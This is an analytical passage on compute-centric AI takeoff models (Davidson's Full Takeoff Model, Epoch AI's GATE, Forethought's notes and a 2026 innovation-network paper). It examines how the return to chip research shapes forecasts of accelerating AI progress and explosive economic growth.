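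The model lowers the hardware return towards zero as H approaches physical limits, so the return must pass through the sensitive region near 1. If chips are already close to their limits when AI takes over the research, a return of 5.2 measured on past data would overstate the pace of further progress. Davidson's strongest case for a slow takeoff includes the possibility that hardware returns are "dying out fast" and that software progress depends on better hardware.

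Even with these brakes, progress speeds up sharply before full automation. The table gives the median doubling times, in years, from the simulation.

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Most of the acceleration in chips comes in the last few years. If the stylised loop started with H doubling every 1.2 years instead of every 2.5, the runaway time at a return of 5.2 would fall from 4.5 years to 2.1, a much larger drop than any plausible increase in the return could produce. Davidson thinks the figures for world output are too optimistic because companies in the model can use new AI systems without delay.

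### The settings that readers disputed

Epoch AI put the model on a website where visitors could enter their own values, and published the code as *Full Takeoff Model*. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had helped Davidson explain the framework, encouraged readers to try it and proposed his own settings. He lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP and left the hardware return unchanged. He also suggested two optional changes, raising the software return from 1.25 to 2.5 and cutting the gap from a factor of 10,000 to 100.

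With these settings, AI could automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028. This roughly matches what Kokotajlo had expected almost two years earlier, when he wrote a story about the coming years. The match is weak evidence for the forecast, because he took the training requirement from his earlier views. But it shows that the model could produce either his timeline or Davidson's much later one with the same assumptions about chips.

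Davidson agreed that the training requirement was important. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave about a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than one year and about a 50% chance of one shorter than three years. With a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, he would raise these to about 40% and 70%.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about the evidence on the software return. Kokotajlo thought that 2.5 fitted the data better and that Davidson had halved the figure. The *Takeoff speeds report* cautions that algorithms improved while the computation available for experiments was growing exponentially, and that progress might have been slower with a fixed supply. Davidson guesses that this alone would reduce an estimated software return of 3 to about 2.

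The stylised formula suggests why this dispute mattered. With the same 27.5% starting growth rate and λ = 1, doubling the software return from 1.25 to 2.5 in a loop where AI improves only algorithms brings the runaway forward from 18 years to six. Doubling the hardware return from 5.2 to 10.4 in a loop where AI improves only chips brings it forward by about six months. When AI improves both, the two returns add up to well over 1 and the software return matters less, but new algorithms could take effect long before factories deliver new chips.

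Other readers did ask about hardware, but mostly about the supply of chips, which the hardware return does not measure. One asked whether the world would have enough chips to run AGI systems once a company had trained the first. The reply was that, with the default settings, training AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one copy for a working year. Another asked whether the model allows time to manufacture hundreds of thousands of new chips and build a supercomputer from them. A third reader asked how much the results depend on the growth model behind the law of motion, which is a more basic question that no choice of r_H can settle.

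## 2025: Epoch AI's GATE and the return to research spending

Epoch AI released GATE, its model of AI and the world economy, in March 2025. GATE uses the same law of motion for chips as the earlier models and starts from Davidson's hardware return of 5.2, but it measures research input as annual spending on chip research in dollars. The paper's settings reduce the return to about 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency per doubling of spending. The whole reduction comes from one multiplication, and Epoch AI's documentation for the same model keeps the return at 5.2.

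### From investment to automated work

*GATE* has three modules. The first converts investment into effective compute. Investment can fund chip purchases, chip research (which raises H), or research on algorithms.

The second module converts effective compute into automated work. At the start, AI can do 10% of all tasks. The share begins to rise once the largest training run reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5 FLOP. Letting AI systems think for longer can make up for a training run that is up to about 300 times too small. Compute that isn't used for training is used to run AI systems, which count as digital workers in the model.

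The third module combines digital workers, human workers and ordinary capital to produce world output. An imaginary planner divides this output between consumption and investment to maximize the value people get from consumption over the long run. By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute each task will require. Automation increases output, and part of the increase pays for more chips and research.

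In this loop, AI systems speed up chip research only by making the world richer and increasing the value of better chips, which leads the planner to spend more on the research. They do not do the research themselves.

### How 5.2 became 1.8

The *GATE* team set the parallelisation exponent, λ, to about 0.4 for both AI software and chips. They took this value from an estimate by Erdil and colleagues for people working on Stockfish, a free chess program. Chess programming is a loose match for chip research, which depends on laboratories and test equipment, and the team calls the estimate only a weak anchor.

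The team then multiplied 0.4 by 0.35 to convert returns to labour into returns to spending, which means that 1% more spending buys only 0.35% more research labour. This gives a λ of 0.14, so doubling the budget raises the rate of progress by 10%, compared with 32% without the conversion.

For diminishing returns, the team divided the original 0.4 by Davidson's 5.2:

λ = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

β = 0.4 / 5.2 = 0.0769

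r_H = 0.14 / 0.0769 = 1.82

The 0.4 cancels out, so the return is 5.2 × 0.35, or about 1.8. To keep H growing at 27.5% a year, the model's starting rate, spending has to grow by about 15% a year if the return is 1.8, but by only about 5% if it is 5.2.

The constant θ makes H grow at that starting rate when the world spends $100 billion a year on chip research. The team estimated the $100 billion from Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion. They assumed that about 100 companies do significant chip research, with the second-largest budget half of Intel's, the third-largest a third, and so on. The total is 5.2 times Intel's budget, or about $90 billion, which the team rounded up. (It is a coincidence that this multiplier is also 5.2.) The permitted range is $10 billion to $1 trillion.

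The parameter table gives the lower value of λ as 0.0625, below the default of 0.14. The text gives it as 0.25, which must be the exponent before conversion, because multiplying it by the team's lower conversion factor, also 0.25, gives 0.0625. The table for software mistakenly swaps the two values, listing 0.0625 as the default and 0.14 as the lower bound.

The range of λ matters because λ and β are separate inputs in the paper. With β fixed at 0.0769, the return is 0.8 at the lowest permitted λ and 13 at the highest. A return of 0.8 is below the acceleration threshold.

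### Whether the conversion is justified

Multiplying λ by 0.35 while leaving β alone makes sense if the return of 5.2 is per doubling of research labour, but a return per doubling of spending needs no conversion. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes the 5.2 as the growth rate of FLOP per dollar divided by the growth rate of cumulative research inputs in real dollars. On that description, a λ of 0.14 should be paired with a β of 0.14/5.2, or about 0.027, which keeps the return at 5.2.

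These are in effect the documentation's values. It lists the return as an input, with a default of 5.2, next to a λ of 0.14, and has no separate entry for β. Epoch AI has therefore published two hardware returns for the same model.

Some conversion could still be right, because the research data behind the 5.2 come from Bloom and colleagues, who adjusted spending for rising wages. But 0.35 is far too low for the historical record. If each 1% of extra spending had bought only 0.35% more research, the cost of an effective researcher would have risen more than 200-fold, or about 13% a year, during the 18-fold rise in chip research they measured between 1971 and 2014. With the growth rates in the earlier illustration, 10% a year for spending and 4% for wages, the factor would be about 0.6 and the return about 3.

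The factor is easier to defend for a sudden increase in spending. If research budgets doubled next year, the number of experienced chip engineers would not, and companies would bid up their pay. With a factor of 0.35, twice the money buys 27% more research at a 57% higher price, which seems plausible for a year or two. Over decades, more people can train as engineers. This is an argument for a low λ with an unchanged long-run return, as in the documentation. (Forethought later reduced the same 5.2 for a different reason.)

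The conversion becomes harder to justify once AI does the research, because the research budget then buys computing time, which gets cheaper as H rises. If AI did all the research on a constant budget, the growth rate of H would be proportional to H^(λ−β), as in the loop behind the acceleration threshold. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.0769, that exponent is about +0.32, so chip progress would speed up. Reproducing this in *GATE* would require setting β to −0.32, but *GATE* only permits values from 0.01 to 1.

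### What the settings change within ten years

Most of the change in GATE happens within a decade or two, and over that period λ matters more than the return. A simplified calculation shows why, using the law of motion without the hardware ceiling. H initially grows at 27.5% a year, and the research budget either stays constant or immediately rises tenfold and stays there. The last two columns give H after ten years as a multiple of its starting value.

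| Settings | r_H | Constant budget | Tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: λ = 0.14, β = 0.077 | 1.8 | 12 | 28 |
| Documentation: λ = 0.14, β = 0.027 | 5.2 | 14 | 37 |
| No conversion: λ = 0.4, β = 0.077 | 5.2 | 12 | 255 |

The returns in the first two rows differ by a factor of almost three, but the outcomes are close. The last two rows have the same return, yet with a tenfold budget the outcomes differ by a factor of seven.

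The return matters so little here because diminishing returns this weak take decades to build up. Suppose spending grows by 5.3% a year, enough to sustain 27.5% growth in H at a return of 5.2. With the paper's settings, H would still be growing by about 24% a year after ten years, though its growth would eventually fall below 10%. For GATE's forecasts, the more important question about the factor of 0.35 is therefore whether it belongs in λ.

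### The ceiling

The return matters a great deal over longer periods. In *GATE*, H starts at 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar and has a ceiling 100,000 times higher, at 10^23. If H grew at a steady 27.5% a year, ignoring the slowdown near the ceiling, it would get there in about 42 years. Yearly research spending would have to reach 100,000^(1/r_H) times its present level, or about 560 times at a return of 1.8 and about 9 times at 5.2. Starting from $100 billion, spending would have to rise to $56 trillion a year at the lower return, which is half of today's world output, or to about $900 billion at the higher return, which is less than 1% of today's world output.

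The slowdown makes the last part of H's increase take much longer. Even if research kept the underlying rate at 27.5%, H would take 67 years to rise by four of the five orders of magnitude, compared with 33 years without the slowdown.

The ceiling also slows growth from the first year. The first doubling of H covers about 6% of the distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, which lowers the growth rate by 6%. Diminishing returns lower it by another 5% with the paper's settings. Doubling research spending along with H would raise the growth rate by only 10%, not quite enough to offset both. Chip progress would therefore slow from the start unless spending rose faster than H, even though 1.8 is above the acceleration threshold. With the documentation's settings, the growth rate would rise by less than 2% over the first doubling, and with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.0769 it would rise by about 18%.

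The ceiling of 10^23 is uncertain. The team began with an estimate that conventional chips could perform at most 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. They multiplied this by the energy a dollar would buy at a tenth of today's electricity price, and spread the result over a ten-year chip life. But the estimate is for low-precision, 4-bit arithmetic. For 16-bit arithmetic, the team gives about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which would put the ceiling near 10^22. To reach it, spending would have to rise about 160-fold at a return of 1.8, or sixfold at 5.2. A ten-year life also seems long in a model where chips wear out at 30% a year. The team acknowledges that other bottlenecks could stop progress earlier, and users can set the ceiling anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25.

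### The cost of expanding quickly

Because better designs improve only new chips, the stock of compute responds slowly to a rise in H. Suppose the world buys just enough chips each year to replace the 30% that wear out. If H doubled overnight and spending stayed the same, the stock of compute would be only 26% larger after one year and 59% larger after three.

That calculation assumes that prices stay constant, but in *GATE* it costs more per unit to expand the stock quickly. Let x be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The default settings multiply the normal price by

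((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

Replacing the 30% of compute that wears out costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as much compute as already exists costs ten times the normal price, and adding twice that much costs 39 times.

The 2 in the formula is an adjustment time of two years, based on data from 635 factory projects, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The team chose the exponent of 4 by judgement. They used 2 for ordinary capital and assumed that chip production would be considerably harder to expand because it needs specialised machines and materials.

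These adjustment costs also reduce the short-run benefit of chip research. The formula measures expansion in compute, not in the number of chips, so a chip that is twice as good counts as twice as much expansion. If the planner spends enough to add 100% to the stock in a year, the same spending with H twice as high would add only 128%, because higher adjustment costs would absorb most of the improvement. The full benefit comes later, when the stock has grown and the same purchases are a smaller fraction of it. The formula may understate the short-run benefit of better chips, because a new generation needs new equipment but a factory does not have to double in size to make chips that are twice as good.

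Research spending has no adjustment cost of its own in GATE, so the planner can multiply the budget immediately. In Davidson's model, spending on chip research grows by 17% a year even after governments and companies recognise the value of AI. GATE's low λ partly makes up for the missing adjustment cost, since a tenfold budget speeds up chip progress by only 38%.

### What the model predicts

With the default settings, the planner invests heavily in AI from the start. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), two members of the GATE team, put optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* puts it at nearly $20 trillion. The model's estimate of actual spending on compute in 2024 is $200 billion. Potlogea and Ho explain the gap partly by the potential gains from full automation, which would capture much of the roughly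 $50 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. But they do not find it entirely clear why actual investment is so much lower.

World output then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho consider the forecast for 2027 extremely unlikely.

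GATE has three optional changes meant to make its projections less aggressive. In the first, the planner undervalues research, as companies do when competitors benefit from their discoveries. In the second, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers who lose their jobs to AI cannot move to other tasks. With all three, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation.

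The first of these changes comes closest to testing the hardware return. In it, the planner counts each dollar of research spending, on chips and on software, as only ten cents. Potlogea and Ho found that this barely changed investment in 2025. The low λ may partly explain this. At λ = 0.14, cutting a research budget by 90% lowers the rate of progress by only 28%, compared with 60% at λ = 0.4, so the planner loses little by undervaluing research.

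Neither Potlogea and Ho nor the launch post reports a run that varies the hardware return alone. According to the launch post for *GATE*, the world could build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades even with modest returns to hardware and software research, but the post does not specify what counts as modest. In the documentation, Epoch AI lists the returns to hardware and software research among the parameters that matter most, along with the compute needed for full automation and the gap between the first new automation and the last. The team based this list on its experience of using the model and planned a proper sensitivity analysis for later. The list may not conflict with Davidson's finding that at least seven inputs mattered more than the hardware return, because software may account for most of the combined effect of the two returns.

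### Reviews from both sides

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought the model far too cautious. In *Comments from Ryan*, he praised its account of how money earned from automation pays for new chip factories, which he considered better than those in earlier models. But he objected that the model effectively ignores AI systems that work faster or better than people. He could not see how more capable AI would speed up research or factory construction in the model, and he suspected that no choice of settings would fix this. The hardware equation supports his objection in the case of chip research, since AI enters the equation only through the budget and users cannot make β negative. The 95th-percentile scenario he ran on the website was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely.

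Potlogea and Ho accept part of this criticism. They agree that GATE could model AI research much more aggressively, and that it cannot produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without much more hardware or economic growth. In GATE, software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. They also note that the model leaves out productivity growth from technologies other than AI. The *GATE* paper explains that including it would, for many settings, make growth accelerate without limit, which is hard to handle in a model where a planner maximises consumption.

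The economist Ben Golub was more favourable. In a review that Epoch AI published, he praised the model for delaying the benefit of better chips but not of better algorithms. His main criticism was that GATE holds constant ρ, the parameter for how easily one task can stand in for another. He expects the relationship between human and AI work to change as AI improves, for example if AI systems that first assist experienced workers later replace or supervise them. The published *GATE* paper lists the constant ρ among its limitations.

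Golub also called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer justification. He questioned whether companies spend too little on research. In a market where the winner takes almost everything, some may spend too much in the hope of gaining a monopoly, and AI research can impose risks on the public that companies do not pay for. If so, making the planner undervalue research would not necessarily make the model more realistic.

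In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the paper, two other economists, Benzell and Fradkin (2025), put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that so many industries could reorganise in two years, and gave housing and clinical trials as examples. He would also have replaced the separate equations for chips and software with a single elasticity between investment and effective compute. There would then be no hardware return to estimate, but users could no longer explore a slowdown in chip progress alone. Both thought the link from compute to automated tasks deserved more attention, because the rest of the model depends on it and the paper gives little evidence for its shape.

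In a guide to the online version, Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It recommends using them for broad patterns because the numbers are "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The program that searches for the planner's best decisions can also fail, especially at unusual settings, so Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results jump. For a comparison of returns of 1.8 and 5.2 on the website, testing nearby values would help show whether a difference in results comes from chip research or from a failed search.

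## 2025: Forethought's estimate for AI doing chip research

In March 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research behind it. Their note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, takes a hardware return of about 5 from Davidson's 2023 report and adjusts it to about 4 for AI systems doing the cognitive work in chip research. Forethought puts the chance that this feedback loop alone could sustain acceleration at very roughly 65%, compared with about 50% for the software loop. They call it a rough research note, shared for feedback, and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They explain each adjustment in only a line or two, and two of the adjustments change what the number measures.

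### Better chips and more chips

Forethought distinguishes two ways AI could increase the supply of computation. In the chip technology loop, AI does the cognitive work of chip research, and existing factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories to make more chips. The hardware return applies only to the first loop, so it excludes new factories and the electricity to run their chips.

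The production loop depends much less on research. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which already gives a return of 1, and any improvement in robot design raises it. Scarce materials could lower the return if they become harder to extract, although innovation has so far more than made up for this. Forethought gives this loop an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

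Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, count a better manufacturing process as chip technology even when the benefit is more chips from the same factory, so the two loops do not divide exactly into quality and quantity.

The sources of past improvement are harder to separate because the historical data measure computation per dollar, which rises both when chips use less energy and when they become cheaper to make. A bigger factory can lower the cost of a chip without any research by spreading its fixed costs over more chips. If past prices fell partly for this reason, a return of 5 overstates the contribution of research.

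### The share of cognitive labour

The starting value of 5 applies when all the inputs to chip research double, including laboratories and test equipment. AI systems would supply only the thinking. Forethought assumes that human cognitive labour makes up 60% of the inputs, so it multiplies 5 by 0.6 to get 3. It cites no source for the 60%.

The multiplication is correct if total research input is proportional to labour^0.6 × equipment^0.4. Doubling labour alone then raises the total by a factor of 1.52, so H doubles three times instead of five. A somewhat lower exponent for labour would be easy to defend. In the model behind Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, cognitive labour and computation for experiments each have an exponent of 0.5. Using 0.5 for labour in chip research would give a return of 2.5.

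GATE also started from 5.2, but treated it as already being a return to labour and multiplied it by 0.35. Applying both factors would give about 1.1, but they depend on incompatible interpretations of what 5.2 measures.

A bigger weakness is that the 60% stays fixed however much AI labour there is. If chip companies had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of electron microscopes, one more researcher would presumably add very little. Davidson guessed in 2023 that unlimited AI labour with no new equipment would speed up chip research about 100-fold. The bottleneck formula can reproduce that limit with a starting labour share of 60% and a ρ of about −0.2. The return to labour then starts at 3 and falls to 1.9 after labour has grown 100-fold, and to 1 after it has grown about 8,000-fold. With ρ at −0.5, the value Davidson used for research tasks, the return falls to 1 after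 a 36-fold increase. Building more laboratories would keep the return higher for longer.

### More capable models

The next step roughly doubles the return, from 3 to 6. (Some plain-text copies of the note show 6.8 because the mark for footnote 8 runs into the number.) Better chips let a company run more AI researchers and also train a larger, more capable model. According to footnote 8, Davidson had estimated that each doubling of the size of a training run produces one to two doublings in the useful output of each FLOP used to run the model. Forethought uses the lower figure, so doubling H provides twice the FLOP and twice the output per FLOP, or four times as much research labour.

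This step doesn't change the hardware return, because doubling cognitive labour still doubles H three times. But AI labour now rises with H² instead of H, so growth in the loop accelerates if 2λ/β is above 1, which means a hardware return above 0.5 would be enough. The 6, and the 4 that follows from it, are returns for the whole loop, and the 4 is close to the original 5 only by coincidence. Entering the 6 or the 4 as r_H in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model would count the capability gain twice, because that model already includes larger training runs producing more capable AI.

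The factor of 2 looks conservative given the evidence Forethought uses for software. Small machine-learning experiments imply that each doubling of training compute yields about 1.2 doublings of output per FLOP, and studies of human productivity imply about two. Applied to chips, these figures would raise the return from 3 to 6.6 or 9. But both kinds of evidence are indirect, and neither comes from AI systems designing chips. If extra training compute stopped producing better researchers, the return would stay at 3.

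### Easy gains and physical limits

Forethought then lowers the 6 to "perhaps" 4, because researchers make the easiest improvements first. The β in the law of motion already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so a further cut is justified only if the return itself is falling. Davidson's estimates provide some evidence that it is, falling from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 afterwards. But starting the chain from 4.3 would give 5.2 here instead of 6, so the cut to 4 is larger than the recent data support.

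Forethought's explicit rule for software is that the return falls by an equal amount with each tenfold improvement and reaches zero at the physical limit. The same rule can be used to test the cut for chips, given an estimate of how far chips are from their limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives two estimates. The first is that the current type of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. The second uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per 8-bit operation, that is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about three million times the present 10^13. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further still.

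Under this rule, the return falls from 6 to 4 when efficiency has covered a third of the distance to its limit on a logarithmic scale. This requires a sixfold improvement if current chips set the limit, or a 140-fold improvement if Landauer's limit applies. If efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, the first would take about six years and the second about 18. The cut to 4 is about right if AI takes over chip research in the early 2030s and nothing replaces today's chips, but too large if a successor arrives. Chips can also become cheaper without using less energy, which would leave more room in H than these limits suggest.

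Finally, Forethought lowers its estimate of the return further because some experts think the current type of chip is approaching fundamental limits. It doesn't say by how much, but thinks the return is still likely to be comfortably above 1. If the return starts at 4 and falls by the same rule, it reaches 1 after a 53-fold improvement with the limit for current chips, or about a 70,000-fold improvement with Landauer's limit. The estimate that current chips can improve 200-fold comes from Epoch AI. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors.) Even at the bottom of that range, the return would stay above 1 until chips had improved 19-fold. Under this rule, the limits mostly determine how long acceleration lasts, and would prevent it from starting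 only if the return had already fallen a long way.

### What would bring the return down to 1

The table shows how the final figure of 4 changes with individual steps. It treats the cut for easy gains as a reduction by a third.

| Change to the chain | Return for the whole loop |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Laboratories grow along with AI labour | 6.7 |
| No cut for easy gains | 6 |
| Start from 4.3 instead of 5 | 3.4 |
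| More capable models add nothing | 2 |
| Cognitive labour is 30% of inputs | 2 |
| Limits of current chips halve the return | 2 |
| Any two of the last three changes | 1 |
| All three | 0.5 |

No single change in the table removes the acceleration. The cognitive share would have to be 15%, or the starting value 1.25, for either alone to remove it. It is easier to imagine two halvings together, especially since they may have a common cause. Near the limits of current chips, progress might depend on increasingly expensive machines, which would lower both the share of cognitive labour and the return.

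### What the 65% implies

A 65% chance of exceeding 1 is surprisingly low for a central estimate of 4. Forethought's software estimate, by comparison, starts from a return of 1.4 for computer-vision programs. Allowances for more capable models and for improvements made after training raise it to about 4, and cuts for limited computation and diminishing returns lower it to 1.2. Forethought gives it a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either way, with values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This implies a 58% chance of exceeding 1, not far from the 50% Forethought states.

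Applying the same factor of three either way around 4 gives a range from 1.3 to 12, all above the threshold of 1. For 65% of such a range to lie above 1, its centre would have to be about 1.4. So either the unquantified cut for physical limits is very large, or Forethought is far less sure of the hardware figure than of the software one. Forethought doesn't show how it arrived at the 65%, which is better read as a judgement than as a result of the chain.

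When AI does both kinds of research, Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75%. If the returns were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded 1 would already be 83%. The lower figure makes sense because the same problem could weaken both loops. For example, human researchers may already be close to the point where experiments limit progress more than intelligence does. These probabilities don't account for regulation or other human decisions to slow AI down. The note gives only qualitative explanations and refers to mathematical work then in preparation, which became the 2026 innovation-network model.

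More recent evidence has been slightly more favourable to software. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, which are still well below 4.

### Why the loop can still be slow

Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading AI system takes about three months, and some improvements to existing systems take much less time. Factories can start making a newly designed chip within weeks, but they need about 12 months to make as many as the world already has. New factories take years to build.

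The 12 months come from how quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling, so Forethought is assuming that production keeps doubling. That requires more factory capacity, which belongs to the other loop. If output stayed constant, making as many chips as already exist would take about 17 months. Half of all chips would then be of the new design, and if that design were twice as good, total computation would be 50% higher than if all the chips were of the old design.

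Designing the chip also takes time. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, chip development can take up to two years and cost more than $100 million. AI might shorten the process considerably. Improvements to ASML's lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, take longer because ASML has to build the new machines and chipmakers have to install them. Advances in basic materials science can take longer still.

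Davidson and colleagues doubt that the slowest parts will hold back the rest. They expect AI to speed up the quick parts first, and the resulting progress to shorten the other delays. They also think materials science contributes less to chip progress than chip design and lithography do. Toby Ord is more cautious in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time needed to complete one round of a feedback loop its generation time. His example is developing a successor to today's most advanced lithography, which could take decades. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth never becomes infinite, however high the return. If each round also improves the technology by the same factor, growth settles at a steady exponential rate. The runaway dates calculated earlier for a loop without delays would then not apply.

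Suppose each three-month round of software research doubles efficiency. After two years, software is 256 times as efficient. A chip loop that takes two years per generation would have to improve H 256-fold in one generation to keep up. Forethought thinks the current type of chip can't improve that much in total.

Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over chip research later than software research, because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices at companies that don't develop AI, the tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows. Some time later, the hardware loops start slowly and then become extremely fast. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology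 shortens the delays in making chips before progress has noticeably slowed.

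## 2026: the innovation-network model and its explosion condition

In April 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research released the mathematical work behind Forethought's note as a working paper. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the economy AI would have to automate before growth kept accelerating without limit. With a hardware return of 5, the threshold is 13% of tasks if automation spreads evenly across all sectors. With a return of 1.8, it would be 23%. Chip research supplies about two-thirds of the feedback behind the 13% figure, so r_H has a more direct effect here than in the Full Takeoff Model or GATE. Both thresholds assume that a shortage of human work never puts a hard limit on what AI can add.

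### How AI labour links the sectors

The model has one sector that produces goods and services and three that do research: on AI software, on chips and on general technology, meaning whatever raises productivity across the economy. Each kind of research follows the law of motion, with its own return. The model is called an innovation network because progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive.

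AI labour connects the sectors. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on an earlier version of the model, defines it in the same way as effective compute. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency, H and output.

In each sector, AI does a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. If AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research, the model combines the two kinds of labour as

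effective labour = human labour^0.8 × AI labour^0.2

Doubling AI labour then raises effective labour by 15%, and a millionfold increase raises it 16-fold. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. Even if the number of people stays the same, each extra unit of AI labour still raises effective labour, but by less than the one before.

### The explosion condition

The condition comes from tracing the effects of a small increase in AI labour through the network. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. Effective labour in chip research then rises by f_H percent, so H eventually rises by f_H × r_H percent. Similarly, software efficiency rises by f_S × r_S percent. Both gains add directly to AI labour.

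The other two gains raise output, which pays for more chips and so increases AI labour. In production, effective labour rises by f_Y percent, and output rises by the same percentage once investment has expanded machinery and buildings to match. General technology improves by f_A × r_A percent, which eventually raises output by f_A × r_A/(1−α) percent, where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Output rises by more than technology does because part of the extra output pays for more machinery.

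Growth is explosive if these four gains add up to more than the original 1%:

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

If the sum is 1.2, an extra 1% of AI labour leads to another 1.2%, then another 1.44%, and so on. If it is 0.8, each round is smaller than the last, and the whole series adds up to 5%.

The slides derive the condition by assuming that machines and chips wear out completely each period, so the stock always equals current investment. Longer-lived equipment would make the economy respond more slowly, but the condition would still be that the four gains add up to more than 1.

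The general test works for any number of sectors. It uses a matrix of how strongly each sector's growth depends on the level of every other sector. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much the network amplifies a small increase, is above 1. With one kind of research and one kind of capital, the test reduces to r + d > 1, the condition in Erdil and Besiroglu's review. The network condition extends theirs by giving chips and software their own terms.

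The table shows the values that go into it.

| Sector | Return | Weight in the condition | Source of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production (f_Y) | none | 1 | none needed |
| Software research (f_S) | about 1 | 1 | Erdil and colleagues (2025 slides) |
| Hardware research (f_H) | 5 | 5 | Bloom and colleagues, chips |
| General research (f_A) | 0.32 | 0.53 | Bloom and colleagues, US economy |

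The last weight is 0.32 divided by labour's share of income, 0.6. For software, the slides list a return of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software, and use 1 as a round number. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues credit the calibration to Bloom and colleagues and to a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues.

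### How much automation is enough

With these weights, AI can meet the explosion condition by doing 20% of the tasks in chip research, even if it does none in the other sectors, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. If it does the same share of tasks in hardware and software research, the threshold is 17%. If it does the same share in all four sectors, the weights add up to 7.53 and the threshold is 13%.

Automating all software research and nothing else gives a sum of exactly 1, on the border between steady and accelerating growth. Automating all of production also gives exactly 1, and automating all general research gives only 0.53. The slides open with a claim by the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner that automating AI research would be enough to set off rapid progress everywhere. The model can't show whether this holds for software alone, because the sum is 0.825 with Stockfish's return and 1.3 with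 the return for other software.

Davidson and colleagues write in the column that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in goods production. The weights in the slides give a ratio of five to one for this comparison. The ratio between chip research and general research is about nine to one, so the column may be describing that comparison instead.

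Automation raises growth well before it reaches the threshold. According to the column, 8% automation would double the economy's long-run growth rate. A simplified calculation gives a similar answer. If the human workforce grows steadily and AI does the same share f of tasks in every sector, automation multiplies long-run growth by

(1 − f) / (1 − 7.53f)

This is 2 at 7% automation, 3.6 at 10% and about 9 at 12%, so a small error in any return has a large effect on the forecast just below the threshold. With a hardware return of 1.8, the 7.53 becomes 4.33, and 13% automation would double growth instead of making it explosive.

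### What happens when the hardware return changes

In the next table, the row for a hardware return of 5 matches the published thresholds. The other rows apply the same condition to different hardware returns and are not from the paper. The sums in the last two columns are not from the paper either. They assume AI does either 80% or all of software research, and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Growth is explosive where the sum is above 1.

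| r_H | Threshold, hardware research only | Threshold, all sectors equally | Sum with 80% of software | Sum with all of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 56% | 23% | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 33% | 18% | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 20% | 13% | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 14% | 10.5% | 1.23 | 1.43 |

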